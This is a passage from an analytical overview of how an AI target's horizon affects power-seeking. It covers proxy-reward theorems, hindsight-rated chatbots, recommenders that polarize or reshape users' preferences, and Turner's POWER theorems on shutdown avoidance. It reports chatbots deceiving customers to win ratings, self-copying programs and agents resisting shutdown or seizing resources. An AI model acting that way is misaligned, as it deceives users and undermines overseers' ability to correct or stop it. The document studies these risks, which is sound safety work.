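The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. On the right, p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the threshold and the result of optimizing an uninformed reward. It is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the uninformed case. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

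On this view, the designer has to specify a safe outcome for the agent, which takes more bits when safe outcomes are rarer. That outcome may be unreachable, so the designer also needs roughly 1/p alternatives.

Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. An outcome for their coding agent is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and they think a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of such records. But D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write one out in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough. The requirement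 becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or particular outcomes are extraordinarily hard to bring about.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences aren't like that, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. In a second version of the theorem, all the outcomes in a group have the same reward, and p is the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't change p much, using a case in which the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups, because an agent could bring about "every home has electricity tonight" much more reliably than any exact sequence of log entries. If p is close to 1 for the groups people care about, the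 designer may need only a few bits.

The theorem doesn't depend on the horizon. An outcome can be an hour or a century of log entries, and the model has no discount factor. If r̂ counts only the first hour while r\* still covers everything that follows, r̂ is a proxy like any other and the theorem applies to it. Many policies may do equally well in the first hour but differ enormously afterwards. The model breaks such ties by a fixed but arbitrary ordering, so the long-run result depends on luck. In practice, a designer could break ties in favour of the action that changes least, though this would help only when the forecasts are equal.

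A short horizon would help more if it also limited what the agent could bring about. If the agent acts for an hour and its effects then fade, optimizing even a badly wrong target can't do much damage. V̄ rises toward V₀, D shrinks, and the designer needs fewer bits. A short target alone doesn't limit the damage this way, because it changes what counts toward the score but not what the agent can bring about. BoMAI's design faced a related problem and needed a locked room as well as a short episode.

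Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of always taking the best-scoring policy, the agent chooses at random from a mix of policies, P, which maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − (KL divergence of P from P₀)

Here P₀ is an even mix of the best uninformed policies, and λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. The second term keeps the agent's behaviour close to that harmless starting point. The agent selects each policy with its original probability multiplied by e^(λ × its forecast), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If λ is 10, the agent selects the three patches, whose forecasts are 0.90, 0.96 and 0.70, with probabilities of about 34%, 62% and 5%. If λ is 100, it selects the second patch more than 99% of the time.

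However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true reward higher than V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out. Since V₀ is at or above the safety threshold, the agent avoids catastrophe and is also more useful than an uninformed one. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them. If λ is too high, the agent becomes dangerous again.

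People who favour short targets can draw on this result, since a rule that chooses from a short list of ordinary actions is already much more limited than an agent that can search every possible policy. They can also point out that the theorem about information assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy continually from human feedback, and short horizons suit this well because people can revise the target between choices.

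### How much can happen in one step

Revising the target between choices does not help if a single choice has already caused the harm. Marklund and colleagues' model is an extreme case. The agent chooses only once, and that choice fixes everything it will ever do, so there are no later steps for a myopic target to exclude.

The machine example has the same problem if its steps are long enough. Suppose the rule chooses a work plan once a month and its target is output during the current 30-day step, which makes it strictly myopic. With the original two-day prevention, working at once yields 26.0 units and prevention yields 28, so the rule chooses prevention. Setting γ to zero therefore does not rule out investments in power.

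Some actions are quick to take but have effects that last much longer. To keep a server running for the next hour, a rule might select a program that copies itself to other machines and restores the server whenever it fails. The copies raise the forecast chance that the server stays up for the hour, but they keep running afterwards, when they no longer help meet the target. They can spread even if all the rule's later choices are harmless. Carlsmith similarly contrasts a plane crash, whose damage is contained, with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to stop as it spreads.

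A natural reply is to make the steps small, and the paper on MONA, a training method that limits how far ahead an agent optimizes, includes advice on how large a step should be. The size of an action is better measured by how much it can change before someone can stop or undo it than by how long it takes. Deleting the only backup of a database takes a second, while reading old log files for a week may change nothing.

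For the server, a designer could keep backups where the system can't reach them, leave password changes off the list, and, when the hour ends, stop any program the system started. This is easiest when each action does one specific thing. An action such as "run this script" is harder to assess because the script can contain thousands of actions, which the rule treats as a single step.

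## The view that long-run targets are needed

People who think long-run targets are needed start from the problem that a target that closes in an hour doesn't count any damage a script does later. Such a target also doesn't count benefits that take years to arrive, so a selection rule that uses it won't favor actions for those benefits.

The arithmetic is much the same as for power with a delayed return. Suppose an action gains b units today and causes a loss of L units d days from now. Over a horizon of H days, it is worth:

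b − L if H is greater than d, and b otherwise

If the loss comes after the target closes, any gain today is enough to justify the action, however large the loss. A discount factor helps only if the harm comes fairly soon. At 0.99 per day, a loss 30 days away changes the choice if it is more than about 1.35 times the gain, but a loss a year away has to be more than about 39 times the gain.

Short targets also leave out benefits that take longer to appear. In the machine example, a rule with a ten-day target never chooses to prevent a breakdown, although two days of prevention would raise output about tenfold over 1,000 days. If a worn bearing causes the breakdown, the short target simply results in the machine being managed badly.

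People could plan for the long run themselves and pick short-run targets that serve their plan, much as a manager sets weekly goals for a five-year plan. This works for patching servers, because it's obvious how a working server today helps next year. It works less well for deciding which research to fund, because people disagree about which short-run results lead to the long-run outcomes they want, and they would like the predictor to help answer that question.

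### Futarchy and its welfare measure

Hanson, in *Futarchy*, describes a form of government that would put such questions to a market. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation after the fact. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it, and a proposal would become law if the market clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare. With W for the welfare measure, the rule is:

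adopt the proposal if E[W | adopted] is greater than E[W | not adopted]

This is the selection rule with two actions and a betting market as the predictor. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Hanson gives the example of a bill to subsidize research. One market estimates real GDP in twenty years if the bill passes and stays in force, and another estimates it if the bill never passes. Traders exchange assets that later pay out in proportion to GDP, and a market's trades are called off if its condition isn't met. The difference between the two prices is the bill's forecast effect on GDP.

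The essay also suggests a way to get good options onto the list. Anyone could pay, say, a million dollars to propose a bill and win ten million if it were adopted. The decision would depend on average prices over a single day, but those prices would reflect events decades away.

The measure extends that far ahead because growth is slow. A research subsidy takes money from other uses now, but most of its benefits may take years to appear, so a market on next year's GDP would miss them. Hanson expects futarchy to speed up growth where people are willing to accept short-term costs. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* argues that nations that always chose the best policies for raising GDP over time would probably be much richer within a few decades.

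Hanson's initial measure is a discounted sum of future GDP, with a discount of a few percent a year. At 3%, a result twenty years away has about 55% of the weight of one today, and a result a century away has about 5%. Legislatures could later add leisure, happiness or artistic achievement to the measure. According to *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, there is no reason to leave out anything that contributes substantially to real welfare, even if the available measurements are noisy.

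A sum over the indefinite future is awkward to bet on because it is never complete. Traders' assets last until officials have taken every measurement the assets refer to, and *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* gives this as a reason to limit how often the official measure changes. Hanson suggests replacing the endless sum with a twenty-year average plus some weight on the official welfare figure at the end of that period. This makes the bets easier to settle, but a policy could then improve its forecast by changing how a later government defines or calculates that figure.

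Even a very long horizon misses some harms. Nobody can collect on a bet if the world has ended, so market prices reflect only the outcomes in which it survives. To correct for this, Hanson proposes that the welfare measure include later estimates of how much risk of destruction the country has run.

A measure that covers decades can also reward gaining power. A policy that seizes a neighbour's oil fields, or weakens a court that might block profitable projects, could raise the forecast of GDP in twenty years. Hanson's wording of the research example removes one such incentive. Because the first market assumes that the bill stays in force, making the bill harder to repeal doesn't raise the forecast. If traders had to allow for repeal, a growth-promoting bill would get a higher forecast if it were harder for later legislatures to repeal.

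Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, argues that people who already recommend policies because statistics suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to take similar advice from markets. This is a reasonable case for listening to the forecasts, but a weaker one for automatically enacting the policies with the best forecasts, because people who receive advice can reject a policy that raises GDP in a way they dislike. Hanson wants the markets to choose policy directly, since voters might otherwise ignore the forecasts. But Hanson calls futarchy untried, so there is no record of which policies would be chosen under a long-run target.

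### Letting raters see the results

Chatbots offer more direct evidence about short targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. If people rate the answers as soon as the conversation ends, the model learns to please them at that moment.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters see the results before giving their ratings. In their main setting, an online shop sells three versions of a product. A chatbot can see the prices and eight features of each, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.

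With ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the chatbot before learning whether the purchase was good. With Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), another model first simulates the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution, and the rater judges the chatbot afterwards. Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 10,000 comparisons for each type of task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the rater and the simulator. They also had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority judgment matched the larger model's in all ten.

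They measured the customer's true utility separately from the ratings. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. If the product meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

In one simulated test, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. Given how utility is scored, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product that failed their requirement. When the model was trained on ratings given with hindsight instead, its average rating fell to 0.41 and average utility rose to 0.18.

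Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with versions of Llama-3-8B, half with each kind of training.

| Training | Rating before seeing the result (1–5) | Rating after seeing it (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots until they found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues don't report how often each chatbot misled customers, but they give examples. In one, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had didn't specify the resolution. Training on immediate ratings also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy at spotting made-up answers in a separate benchmark from 57% to 50%, while its accuracy after hindsight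 training was 58%.

This is good evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a bad target, but weaker evidence that targets need a long horizon. The television's resolution was fixed before the conversation started, and the customer found out later. A short-run target that checked the chatbot's claims against the product list would have caught the same lies. A television that breaks after three years would be a better test of delayed harm, because nobody can look up the failure on the day of the sale.

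For harms that do take time, Liang and colleagues calculate how large an error the rater can make by seeing only a limited way ahead. If rewards at each step range from 0 to 1 and the rater sees N steps ahead, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). At a γ of 0.9, this maximum is 9 if the rater sees no further steps, about 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with fifty. The rater may therefore need to see quite far ahead, but a simulator is likely to be less reliable over longer periods.

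The simulation also has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer. Otherwise, the chatbot might earn a high rating by making the simulator's predictions more optimistic. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Even then, raters usually saw the result only for the product the customer bought. In one failure, the chatbot said that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, though a $770 one had them too. The customer wanted the lowest price but bought the $950 one, having heard nothing about the other two. Seeing afterwards that its racks were adjustable wouldn't have revealed that a cheaper model had them too.

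Hindsight ratings also reward whatever the chatbot did to bring about a good result, which is why MONA has overseers rate actions before seeing their results. In this experiment the chatbot could do little except describe products. It had no way to gain resources or change what the customer wanted, so the experiment couldn't show whether a longer horizon would encourage either.

### Recommenders with longer horizons

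Recommender systems, which choose what people see in feeds, shops and music apps, already use forecasts this way on a large scale. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice in which a model predicts the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, and the system shows the item with the highest chance. This practice follows the MAX rule, with a target that may close within seconds.

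*RecoMind* (2025) reports that ranking by immediate response works well in the short term but can produce repetitive, narrow content. A recommender that shows a cooking fan only pasta videos may get a click each time, even as the user grows tired of pasta. *RecoMind* uses reinforcement learning to optimize a whole session instead of the next click, and reports better results over the session. It adds that companies might hesitate to switch because converting an existing system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky.

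Other recommenders look beyond a single visit. *Impatient Bandits* describes one by Maystre and colleagues that keeps the usual forecast of brief engagement and adds a forecast of "stickiness", or how strong a listening habit the user will form with an item. Suppose 30% of users would play a funny clip once, while 10% would try a podcast and go on to play twenty more episodes on average. The clip gets more first plays per user (0.3 against 0.1), but the podcast gets more total plays (2.1 against 0.3).

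Measuring such effects directly is slow. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that data on user retention is sparse and hard to attribute to particular recommendations. Its recommender uses signals that appear sooner, including negative reactions and signs of users going down a "rabbit hole" of related items. Using these signals significantly improved engagement and retention in long-running experiments on live users.

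These results support the claim that a very short target can neglect things that matter later, even to the company. They are weaker evidence about whether users are better off. A longer engagement target counts the loss when people get fed up and leave, but not the harm to people who stay up late every night using the product and regret it. The target would have to measure something other than engagement to include that harm.

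### When the easiest user to please is a changed one

A recommender with a longer horizon can also earn a higher score by changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender (discount factor γ = 0) with a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99) on simulated users. Both were trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

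Each user's taste and each item's content are directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite of what the user likes. Tastes start near 130 degrees and gradually move towards whatever the user expects to see. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable when their tastes are around 80 degrees and much more predictable around 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes have moved to 270.

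The long-horizon recommender moved users there. The short-horizon one pushed them in the same direction, but much less strongly, while users who saw random content tended to drift towards 80. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's content against three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to score the content | Short-sighted (γ = 0) | Long-horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
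| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes they would have had with random content | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement, but its content scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. For example, content at 270 degrees scores −0.77 for a user whose taste is at 130 degrees, but scores 1 once that user's taste has moved to 270.

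The short-sighted recommender changed people too, so setting γ to zero doesn't prevent influence. But the recommender doesn't meet the test for power-seeking, because its choices would stay the same if the effect on users' later tastes were removed from its forecasts. It gives no weight to later engagement. Real recommenders also retrain on behaviour they have already influenced, which is a separate way for the effects of short-sighted choices to build up.

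Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that not every real setting is like this. Their result therefore shows that a longer horizon can lead a recommender to change preferences, but not how often this happens. They also found that penalizing preference shifts kept the long-horizon recommender much closer to users' original tastes but reduced engagement.

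Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that could make its users more politically extreme. It recommended a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source to each simulated user 30 times and received one point per click. Its discount factor γ was 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation counted almost as much as a click on the first.

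The five users had different chances of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and 10% for content from each other source. Seeing content from the opposing side raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on their own side's content, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

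The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed content from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. Then it switched to content from the user's own side, which got extra clicks because the user had become more partisan. It did not use this strategy on centrists, since it had no way to polarize them, but it did use it on partisan users it hadn't encountered in training.

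A small calculation shows how this depends on the horizon. Suppose the recommender already knows that the user is the strong left user, and that each right-wing item raises the chance of a click on left-wing content by a tenth of its current value. It can either show only left-wing items or start with one or more right-wing items, using the number that brings the most clicks overall.

| Recommendations counted | Expected clicks, left-wing only | Expected clicks, right-wing first | Right-wing items shown first |
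|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 1 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 10.52 | 6 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 17.95 | 7 |

Polarizing the user increases total clicks only over nine or more recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagrams explain why a one-step target gives no incentive to polarize. A recommendation can change the user's opinions, but that change affects later clicks and not the click on the recommendation itself. They didn't train a short-sighted recommender for comparison, so their experiment doesn't measure how much difference the horizon makes.

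The simulation also gives little idea of how much real platforms stand to gain from manipulation, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into it. A simple policy that recommended ten items at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. This suggests that a recommender can avoid manipulation without losing many clicks, but training may not find such a policy, since repeated runs kept producing the polarizing strategy.

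### Counting the harm without rewarding the change

A longer horizon can bring delayed harm into the target, but it can also make changing people worthwhile, and these effects needn't appear at the same horizon. Suppose that polarized users leave the service after 20 recommendations, and that the recommender has to decide at the outset whether to polarize the strong left user. With a horizon of eight or fewer recommendations, polarizing the user doesn't increase total clicks. With a horizon of nine to 26, it does. From 27 onwards, the clicks lost when the user leaves outweigh the extra clicks before then, so the recommender again leaves the user alone. Moderately lengthening a short target can therefore lead the recommender to polarize a user it would otherwise have left alone. If polarized users instead stay and keep clicking, no horizon is long enough to help, because their engagement never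 falls.

It matters more whether the later measurement uses the preferences people started with or the ones they have by then. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the customer states a requirement before the conversation, and the true utility depends on how well the purchase meets it. A chatbot scored that way would gain nothing by persuading the customer to want something else. An engagement target uses whatever people like when they click, so changing what they like can raise the score. Hanson's welfare measure would have the same problem if legislatures added happiness to it, because a policy that made people easier to satisfy would raise measured happiness.

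Holding a system to people's original preferences can also cause problems. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone may become interested in politics without any push from the recommender, and a recommender that kept using their old profile would serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues likewise don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static. Whether the horizon is short or long, someone still has to judge which changes people would endorse and which merely suit the recommender.

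Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest splitting a recommender into parts. One part would represent the user and wouldn't plan ahead, while others would use long horizons on behalf of groups such as content creators. This might remove the incentive to change users to get more clicks from them later, but the other parts could still have an incentive to influence users because, for example, a musician's long-run income also depends on what listeners come to like.

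Even if the standard is fixed in advance, power can still be useful in other ways. A shopping assistant scored a year later against the customer's original request has no reason to change the customer's taste, but it might score higher by controlling which products the shop stocks or by making itself hard to replace before the year is up.

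## Does a longer horizon by itself make power pay?

The shopping assistant could gain from making itself hard to replace because its target stays open for a year. Similarly, the machine gains from preventing stoppages only if its target runs for at least 22 days. But these cases were easy to construct, and they don't show how often a longer horizon has this effect. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about the best course of action for a very large range of targets at once. Several of the theorems depend on how much weight the target gives to the distant future.

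### How the theorems measure power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step. At any time the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agent sees the state and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the discount factor γ applies to these rewards as before. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted reward.

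A selection rule fits this model if its predictor uses the correct probabilities and forecasts each action assuming that the best available choices will follow it. The action with the best forecast is then one an optimal policy would take.

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V\*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect to earn under a particular reward function R. They average over many reward functions and write the result in capitals, to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense:

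POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts a total that could grow without limit as γ approaches 1 into something like an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which it must move permanently to one of n others has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the expected value of the highest of n draws, which is 3/4 when there are three others.

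An action seeks POWER, compared with another, if it leads on average to states with more POWER. Which of two actions seeks POWER can depend on γ. In Turner's example, two roommates make an agreement that gives one of them short-term POWER, by letting them pick today's ice cream shop, and the other long-term POWER, by letting them pick where the two live next year.

### Settling or waiting

In a small example of how the horizon matters, an agent can either settle or wait. If it settles, it stays in state A permanently. If it waits, it spends one step in state W, then chooses B, C or D and stays there permanently. Each of the five states has a reward drawn independently between 0 and 1. Turner's essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019) uses the same game with two final states after W instead of three.

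Write A, W and so on for the states' rewards, and M for the highest of B, C and D. If the weights on all future steps are scaled to add up to 1, settling is worth A, while waiting is worth:

(1 − γ)W + γM

When γ is 0, only the next state counts, so waiting is better if W has a higher reward than A, which is true for half of all reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the single step in W hardly matters, and waiting is better unless A has the highest reward of the four final states, so waiting is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

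The values in between are easy to find. Since A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below a given number in that range is the number itself. The share of reward functions that favour waiting is therefore the expected value of waiting:

(1 − γ)/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

If the agent must pass through k states before it reaches the choice, each with an independent reward, the share is 1/2 + γᵏ/4.

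| Discount factor γ | Share favouring waiting, 1 passing step | Share favouring waiting, 30 passing steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 51.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 68.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% | 75% |

The longer options take to arrive, the more far-sighted an agent must be for them to matter. A strict cut-off makes the difference sharper. The share is exactly half if the target closes within the 30 passing steps, and 62.5% if it closes after 60 steps.

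In the one-step version, W has a POWER of 3/4 and A has a POWER of 1/2 whatever γ is. Waiting therefore counts as POWER-seeking even when γ is 0, although an agent with that γ would wait only for the reward in W itself. Removing the three options from its forecast wouldn't change its choice, so waiting fails the test for power-seeking introduced with the selection rule. A longer horizon makes the target include what the agent later does with the options in W, but the number of options stays the same.

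### What the theorems prove about γ

The results at both ends of the table hold more generally. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that every available action is equally likely to be optimal when γ is 0, the result of each action is certain, and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the example. Turner also proves that, for continuous reward distributions, an action's chance of being optimal changes continuously with γ. A slightly far-sighted agent therefore has at most a slight tendency to keep its options open, and this tendency does not appear suddenly at any value of γ.

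Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of final options, and one set is strictly larger. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* proves that, for γ close enough to 1, the action leading to the larger set seeks POWER and is more likely to be optimal. In one tic-tac-toe position, for example, one move continues the game and leaves five possible final boards, while each of the other moves ends it immediately. With random rewards on the final boards, continuing is optimal half the time, and each of the other moves is optimal a tenth of the time.

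If the model represents shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, and many other final states are available, few reward functions make shutdown the best final state. The same reasoning applies to the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

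The later version of the theorems drops the requirement that rewards be independent draws. It starts from any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its numbers among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. Turner and colleagues prove their broadest results for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. They show that an action that strictly seeks POWER in that limit also does so for γ close enough to 1, but leave a similar extension for optimal actions to future work.

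Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every discount factor. If the agent in the example could also stay in W, waiting would offer the same options as settling, with W in place of A, plus others. Waiting would then be optimal for most reward functions, in the same sense, at any γ from 0 to 1. They say that few environments have the exact symmetry this result requires, which is why the results for long horizons apply more widely.

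Even a very far-sighted agent can act optimally without seeking POWER. In one of their examples, going north lets the agent reach three final states, while going north-east lets it reach only two of those three. Going north leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to the best final state.

### What changes for a single target

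These results describe shares of reward functions, but a selection rule has one target. In the settling-or-waiting example with one passing step, it's possible to work out what happens to each reward function as γ rises from 0 to 1:

| Effect of raising γ from 0 to 1 | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|
| Waiting is better throughout | 45% |
| Settling is better throughout | 20% |
| The best action changes from settling to waiting | 30% |
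| The best action changes from waiting to settling | 5% |

If A is 0.8, W is 0.5 and M is 0.9, waiting becomes better once γ exceeds 0.75. But if A is 0.7, W is 0.9 and M is 0.6, waiting is better only while γ is below about 0.67, so a more far-sighted agent settles and gives up its options. If waiting led to a single final state instead of three, lengthening the horizon would switch the better choice from settling to waiting in one case in six, and from waiting to settling equally often. A longer horizon favours waiting overall only because waiting leads to more options than settling does.

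A low discount factor γ may also give less protection than the averages suggest. Turner proves that if each action has only one possible result and the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, the optimal actions are the same at every γ above 0. The agent takes the shortest route to the rewarded state. If that route requires taking control of a locked room, an agent with a γ of 0.01 will do so just as an agent with a γ of 0.99 would, because there is no nearer reward to prefer. But a strict cut-off before the agent can reach the rewarded state removes the incentive, since every action then scores zero.

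Uncertainty makes the discount factor matter again. Suppose one action has a 1/2 probability of reaching the rewarded state at once and otherwise never reaches it, while another is certain to reach it one step later. The gamble is better only when γ is below 1/2. Forecast targets usually involve this kind of uncertainty, so their horizon will often matter. Its effect depends on what else the target rewards along the way.

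### Measuring POWER in mazes

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured how POWER is spread across gridworlds, which are simulated grids where an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Each cell's reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm found the optimal behaviour for each sampled set of rewards.

In a maze, a very short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. By definition, when γ is near 0, POWER is approximately the expected highest reward among the cells the agent can reach in one move, including its current cell. That gives about 4/5 at a junction with three exits, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end.

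A far-sighted agent had the most POWER in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compared two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the far corner is at least 10 steps away, while from the other, more central one, no cell is more than 7 steps away. A short-sighted agent had about equal POWER at both, but a far-sighted one had more at the central junction. Harris varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99 to show the shift, and found the same pattern in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

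The horizon therefore affects which positions are useful as well as how useful they are. A nearby junction is still valuable at a short horizon, which fits the argument that short targets can reward power that is quick to gain. But the maps exaggerate the differences in POWER at long horizons, because Harris scaled each map's colours to its own highest and lowest values. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER can differ by at most 1 − γ. At a γ of 0.99, neighbouring cells differ by no more than 0.01.

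This makes sense because a patient agent in the wrong part of the maze can walk to a better one, unless a door has locked behind it. The theorems about final options concern irreversible choices of that kind, and shutdown is the usual example. If an operator switches a system off for an hour and then restarts it, the system may lose very little of a target that covers the next century, but it could lose all of a target that covers only that hour.

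### A target is a choice, not a random draw

The most direct objection to applying the theorems is that nobody picks targets at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this "designer neutrality". The relevant question is how systems will behave given the choices their designers actually make. If most reward functions favour power, Thorstad argues, it follows at most that designers should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

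In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those two values could have been swapped, but that possibility isn't evidence that this person will rob her, or that their decency is a matter of luck. Reassigning an agent's rewards describes a different agent, and whether that agent was likely to exist depends on how people design and train AI systems.

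This objection is stronger against a selection rule than against a trained agent, because a designer can check directly whether a longer horizon makes the chosen target favour power, as in the stoppage calculation for the machine. The share of other targets that would favour power then doesn't matter. That share is more useful as a warning to someone who is about to write a long-run target and hasn't yet checked what it rewards.

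The number of final states also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can easily get agents to retire there, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one place, in which case counting states was a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

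The second answer is clearly right for a forecast target. If the target is a machine's output, every Dreamland state scores zero, so adding a million of them doesn't change the choice. Similarly, if B, C and D differ only in ways the target ignores, waiting offers one option rather than three, and its share falls from 3/4 to 1/2 even for the most far-sighted agent.

John Wentworth, in a review beneath *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, suggests a better reason to expect long horizons to favour power. The paper's model treats the world as a single state with no parts, so it can't easily represent resources. In a real-time strategy game, players can build, move and destroy almost anything given enough time, so the distant future of the game depends mainly on a few resource counts. Agents that want to influence distant events, whatever those events are, will then compete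 for the same few things nearby. Turner agreed with the criticism. Wentworth's argument is informal, but it can be applied to an individual target by checking which present quantities its long-run forecast depends on and whether other people need them too.

### Staying on and taking over

Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the serious worry is about systems that disempower people. An agent could resist being switched off without trying to control anyone. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Even if it didn't reduce them, a preference for more options need not be strong enough to justify a catastrophe.

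Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. A group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it, so each has complete power over the order. Power becomes something to compete over when people want different things and won't give way.

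Harris's experiments with two agents include a case closer to the worry. When the agents were far-sighted enough, one of them gained POWER from being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor. But actually trapping it would have left the first agent with less POWER, because it would have had to stand at the entrance and give up some of its own options.

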